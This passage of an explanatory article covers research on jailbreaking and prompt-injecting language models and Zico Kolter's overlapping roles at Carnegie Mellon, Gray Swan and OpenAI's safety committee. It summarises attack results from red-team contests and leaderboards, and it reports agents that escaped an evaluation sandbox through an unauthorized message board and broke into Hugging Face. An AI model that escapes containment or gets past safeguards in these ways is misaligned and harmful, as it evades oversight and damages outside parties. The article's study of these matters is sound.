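That last claim failed within weeks. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) attacked the numbers that a model converts words into, rather than the words. Zou and colleagues had tried this kind of attack and reported success rates of 9.6% on Llama 3 and 15.7% on Mistral. With a few simple changes, Schwinn reached 100%. The attack requires a copy of the model, and Zou and colleagues had called the setting unrealistically strong. Schwinn conceded that the result might not carry over to attackers who can only type.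 But Zou and colleagues had used these attacks to represent the worst case, so it was fair to test the claim with them.

Typed attacks have also exposed weaknesses in these defenses. Rando and colleagues cite two further studies from 2024 as evidence that defenses of this family cannot reliably prevent harmful behavior. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) extends the criticism to jailbreak defenses in general, arguing that stronger attacks adapted to the defense get past them. Circuit breakers made many existing attacks much less effective, but they came with no guarantee like the certified radius for images.

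### The 2025 agent competition

By 2025 the group was also studying AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a payment system. Agents can do damage that chatbots cannot, and they read material written by outsiders. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into that material or into the conversation to make the agent break its operator's rules.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, reports on a public contest held from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 leading models, several of which had not yet been released, in 44 simulated situations. In one, an attacker tried to get a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. Automated judges ruled on each attempt,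 and human experts from government institutes heard appeals. The prize pool was $171,800, and the sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model broke its rules on every type of target behavior. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly in conversation.

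The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. A single attempt produced violations for 20% to 60% of the target behaviors, depending on the model, and 10 to 100 attempts produced them for nearly all the behaviors on nearly all the models. Because the selected attacks had already worked on at least one model, these figures measure how often existing attacks work on other models more than how hard it is to devise a new one. The attacks also worked on models that had not been in the contest, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer, and giving a model more time to reason made little difference.

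### Doubts about progress

Rando and colleagues think the field has a deeper problem. In 2025 they titled their paper "Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate". They gave the version for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, the blunter title "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress".

In image classification, they argue, researchers agreed that an attack succeeded if a change smaller than some limit produced a wrong label. They could search for the worst such change automatically, and could sometimes prove that none existed. Even so, a decade of work left this narrow problem largely unsolved. For a chatbot, "harmful" has no formal definition, and an attacker may type anything. Automated search over text works poorly, so a defense that withstands it may still fail against a patient human attacker. Companies also change their models without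 notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

Rando and colleagues list the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues among early work that used simple text matching as a crude stand-in for harm. Many later evaluations count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if the content is useless to an attacker. Zou and colleagues did say that they required a reasonable attempt at the task and that human judgment might be needed. Their percentages are best read as rates of compliance, which can be much higher than the rate of answers that are actually dangerous.

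Rando and colleagues also set out the opposing case, which is that researchers may have moved from a toy problem to the real one, which would explain slower progress, and that newer models seem harder to attack. They accept that the second point is probably true of typical attacks, but see little improvement against the worst ones. They advise researchers to pick narrow, well-defined problems again, as the work on small pixel changes did.

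### Jailbreak resistance in 2026

Results from 2026 show a wide gap between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July by FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reported that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300, whereas the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. FAR.AI had tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro two months earlier. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reported that attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, and that a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor worked unchanged.

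Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has more recent figures, though they come from Kolter's own company. In a public contest in November 2026, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at 0.3%, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 230 attempts, if attempts succeeded independently. In practice skill matters a great deal, since participants averaged well over a thousand attempts each, yet only 1,179 of the 4,508 ever succeeded. The overall rate is close to the 3.4% recorded in 2025, but the tasks and models differed, so this doesn't show that defenses haven't improved.

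The strongest safeguards also have known gaps. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, so the company took both offline for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the reason to be a reported jailbreak, and that the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor, previously known software flaws. It added that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak for the model's cybersecurity safeguards, but that perfect resistance was probably not possible for any model. Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity.

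Attackers may not need a technical method. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that testers from the US Government Accountability Office covertly approached ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four first refused, then gave information that the office judged viable for planning attacks.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement in the best models is due to the 2023 paper. The companies promised at the time to work on such attacks, but they also had years of handwritten jailbreaks to learn from. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard for safeguards includes only defenses that some developers already use, so at least part of the gap between models comes from uneven adoption.

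Since some jailbreaks will keep working, the industry has begun to consider how to rank them. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading each one by the capability it unlocks, how broad its effect is and how easy it is to use. The 2023 strings would probably have rated high on breadth and ease but lower on capability, because the chatbots of 2023 were much less able to help with dangerous tasks.

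## Kolter's roles at Carnegie Mellon, Gray Swan and OpenAI

Kolter helps decide whether OpenAI may release the kind of model that his lab and his company attack. He took on most of his current roles in 2024. That year he became head of Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department, and in August he joined OpenAI's board, having already co-founded Gray Swan. In September he became chair of the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). His post at Bosch predates all of these roles.

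The OpenAI safety committee that Kolter now chairs was weaker when he joined it. OpenAI described the committee's job as making recommendations, and chief executive Sam Altman was a member until he left later that year. By November 2025, the committee had four members and the authority to halt a release, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), an Associated Press article based on an interview with Kolter.

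### What the committee can do

In October 2025, OpenAI moved its business into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control through its power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan on behalf of the charity's beneficiaries and agreed not to object in return for commitments.

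The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the committee's powers. The committee oversees OpenAI's safety practices in developing and deploying models. It can demand protective measures or halt a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A separate contract must give the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

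Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, so their main effect was to make those powers harder to take away. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the change, called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the original plan in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The practical extent of the approval right is unclear. Not For Private Gain's follow-up report (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had published neither the contract nor its interpretation of "safety and security".

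Both agreements keep the chair of the SSC off the company's board. Neither gives a reason, but the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that one aim of the state's review was to stop the company's financial interests from diluting the safety mission. The company's directors must ignore stockholders' interests when they decide safety matters, and a chair who is not a director has no such interests to ignore. Kolter may still attend all the board's meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. In early September 2026 he was the only one of the Foundation's ten directors who was not on the company's board.

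That arrangement addresses the conflict between OpenAI's mission and its investors, but not a director's interest in an outside company that does business with OpenAI.

### Gray Swan as a business

Gray Swan raised $40 million in May 2026, in a round led by the venture capital firms Wing and Madrona. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), the company's announcement, says that Gray Swan had more than 20 customers and that 11 recent system cards, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, cited its work. The announcement calls Kolter chief scientist and co-founder, a larger role than the advisory one in his Schmidt Sciences profile.

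Gray Swan has three main products. Arena runs public competitions in which more than 15,000 people have attacked AI models. Shade runs automated attacks on a customer's system before launch, and Cygnal monitors systems in use and blocks dangerous behavior. The company trains the models behind Shade and Cygnal on attacks collected in Arena, so its work for AI developers also improves the products it sells to other businesses.

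Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* reports that Gray Swan's annual recurring revenue grew more than tenfold in two quarters, without giving the amount. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and Google DeepMind as developers that use Gray Swan's technology internally. Madrona mentions Kolter's seat on OpenAI's board twice while explaining why it invested. Madrona has good reason to praise a company it has just funded, but the page shows that it considered the seat worth advertising.

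### How the roles could conflict

Nothing public suggests that Kolter has favored Gray Swan, and no named critic seems to have set out the problem in detail. It can be inferred from the roles:

1. OpenAI uses Gray Swan's tests and cites them in system cards.
2. The SSC reviews safety evidence before a release. When that evidence includes Gray Swan's results, the chair is judging the work of a company he co-founded.
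3. Delaying a model costs OpenAI money, and rejecting a test as inadequate could cost Gray Swan business. Either decision could therefore affect Kolter's company.
4. OpenAI's rivals are customers too. Kolter receives confidential information about OpenAI while his company tests its competitors' unreleased models, so both sides have to trust him to keep what he learns separate.

The bias could be toward leniency or strictness. A supplier might go easy on a customer, but a company that sells AI security gains when developers have to do more testing. And if Kolter approved a model that then did serious harm, Gray Swan's reputation would suffer along with his own.

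How much this matters depends partly on the financial ties involved, and little about them is public. OpenAI probably pays Gray Swan. Link describes OpenAI as a user of Gray Swan's platform and quotes a partner at Wing who counts leading AI developers among the company's customers. OpenAI was also one of the sponsors of the 2025 agent competition. But the announcement gives no contract terms, and there appear to be no public figures for OpenAI's payments, for Kolter's stake in Gray Swan (a co-founder would normally have one), or for any financial interest he has in OpenAI.

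No recusal rule is public either. In the California agreement, the company promises "robust" conflict-of-interest policies throughout OpenAI, but according to Not For Private Gain, it has not disclosed the details. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a rule keeps Kolter out of decisions involving Gray Swan.

The agreement's more specific safeguards mostly don't apply to Kolter. Most of the company's directors must be independent, and its board judges whether an outside relationship compromises them, but he is not one of its directors. Annual training on conflicting duties is required only for people who sit on both boards. A broader provision does cover his work. Under the company's charter, safety decisions, including those of SSC members, may take account only of the mission and not of "any other interest". That rules out favoring Gray Swan, but it doesn't require anyone to disclose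 a stake or recuse themselves.

Not For Private Gain lists six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to "OpenAI or its market". Four of them run companies that buy from OpenAI, including board chair Bret Taylor, whose company Sierra builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. The report leaves Kolter off the list without explaining why. He seems to fit its description, since Gray Swan works for OpenAI and its main competitors, and a supplier has at least as much reason as a customer to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

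Kolter's university post creates a smaller conflict, because Andy Zou was his doctoral student while serving as Gray Swan's chief technology officer. An adviser has a say over a student's degree, and here the two also shared a business interest. This conflict is also an inference from their roles, and Carnegie Mellon may have private arrangements to manage it.

### Divestment and recusal

Two people close to Kolter have dealt with similar conflicts in public. One is Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who helped found Gray Swan. He gave up his stake in July 2024, while the center's political arm was backing a California AI safety bill and the bill's opponents were suggesting he stood to profit from it. Divesting removes the financial motive regardless of the stake's size.

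Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026, is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. According to the Foundation, he will recuse himself in his government job from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal protects the government's work from his tie to OpenAI but doesn't limit what he does on the SSC.

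If Kolter followed Christiano's example exactly, he would stay out of Gray Swan's work on AI models from OpenAI and its rivals. As Gray Swan's chief scientist, he would then have little to do for some of its most important customers. He could instead step aside when the SSC discusses Gray Swan's results, but the committee would then lose its specialist in adversarial testing during discussions of such tests. If he sold his shares instead, the committee would keep its specialist, but he would still be judging his employer's work unless he also left his job there. Publishing his stake and the SSC's recusal rule would be much less disruptive than any of these options, and would let outsiders judge how serious the conflict is.

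### The case for Kolter and the committee's record

The main argument for Kolter is that he understands the evidence. Few board members of any company have spent years finding ways around the safeguards they are asked to approve. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, told O'Brien that Kolter "seems like a good choice" for the position. People usually gain this experience by working with AI developers, so there might not be many equally qualified candidates without commercial ties.

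Others doubted whether his expertise covered the right risks. When Kolter joined the board in 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, reported finding no statements by him on alignment or extreme risks. Stein-Perlman added that Kolter had not signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but said he had heard that Kolter's views on adversarial robustness were good. The criticism has since lost some of its force. In the 2025 interview, Kolter named bioweapons, cyberattacks, the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and chatbots' effects on mental health among the SSC's concerns. He said that the committee's work was not limited to "existential concerns", but none of this shows how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

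In that interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Six months later, in May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested delays twice, according to Not For Private Gain. He said its requests for more information had delayed a model on many other occasions, and he reported no pushback when the committee used its authority.

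This testimony is the best public evidence that the SSC does more than approve what OpenAI's management wants. Not For Private Gain accepted it as grounds for rating OpenAI "compliant" with the commitment that the committee can halt releases. But the testimony leaves out which models were delayed, for how long and over what concern. The absence of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they were willing to accept.

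Not For Private Gain's main complaint is that the SSC lacks the capacity to oversee the company. All its members are part-time directors, and the report found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to run its grant programs, and had no chief executive six months later. At the same trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Calvin, who co-signed the report, had told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's group could hire staff.

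The criticism is fair as far as public information goes. A committee that receives its evidence from the company needs people who can check it, and Kolter also runs a department and advises a company on research. The committee may, however, have staff that OpenAI has not announced. The California agreement also requires the company to supply, free of charge, the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs. The Foundation's board, on which Kolter sits, settles any disagreement about what is reasonable, so it can demand more staff if the committee is short of them.

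Not For Private Gain also faults the rules that the committee oversees. The Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI decides whether a model is safe to release, commits the company to a review at least once a year. In September 2026 the framework was 17 months old and did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI had said in August that it would update the framework.

### The Hugging Face break-in

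The committee faced its hardest public test in July 2026, when AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation involved a model that OpenAI never planned to release. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were getting out of their test environments.

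OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company missed the warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests, and within days the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company had software for monitoring its models' reasoning but was not running it on these tests.

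Very little is known about the SSC's part. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in July that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident. OpenAI's August account does not mention the committee. Not For Private Gain says it is unknown whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier escapes. The leaders responding to the outage had missed the significance of those escapes, so the committee may well have heard nothing about them until after the break-in.

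The committee's power to halt releases didn't help here, because the harm occurred during testing. Its wider authority did apply, because the California agreement covers model development as well as deployment. Whether the committee could have prevented the break-in depends on whether information reached it in time. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run, but it didn't say in its August account when the committee must be told.

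### A new member and a letter from dismissed staff

Christiano's appointment addresses part of the earlier criticism. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He was encouraged that other SSC members took the issue seriously, but thought the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee's proceedings are confidential, so its own work does not yet meet that standard.

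Christiano's appointment also affects whether the Foundation meets a commitment to the attorneys general. By late October 2026, the Foundation needed a second director who, like Kolter, did not sit on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that Christiano was joining both boards, but the Foundation says he will be only a non-voting observer on the company's. The Foundation says he satisfies Delaware's version of the commitment. California's slightly different version calls for a "current" director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read strictly, that could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025.

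In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the SSC and two other internal bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They denied leaking information to the press and said they had followed the company's norms at the time. The letter gives only their side of the dispute. It treats the SSC as having responsibility for how OpenAI treats its safety staff, but doesn't accuse Kolter or the committee of any failure.

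The three asked OpenAI to give outside safety assessors the access that Altman had promised in September, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to set clear rules for working with outside organizations. OpenAI acted on the first request in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, but not Gray Swan, as the first organizations to work inside the company. The rules for these assessors include a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so OpenAI has at least publicly recognized that the people who check its models can have conflicts of interest. However, Huo (2026) writes in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the program appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had said he would grant.
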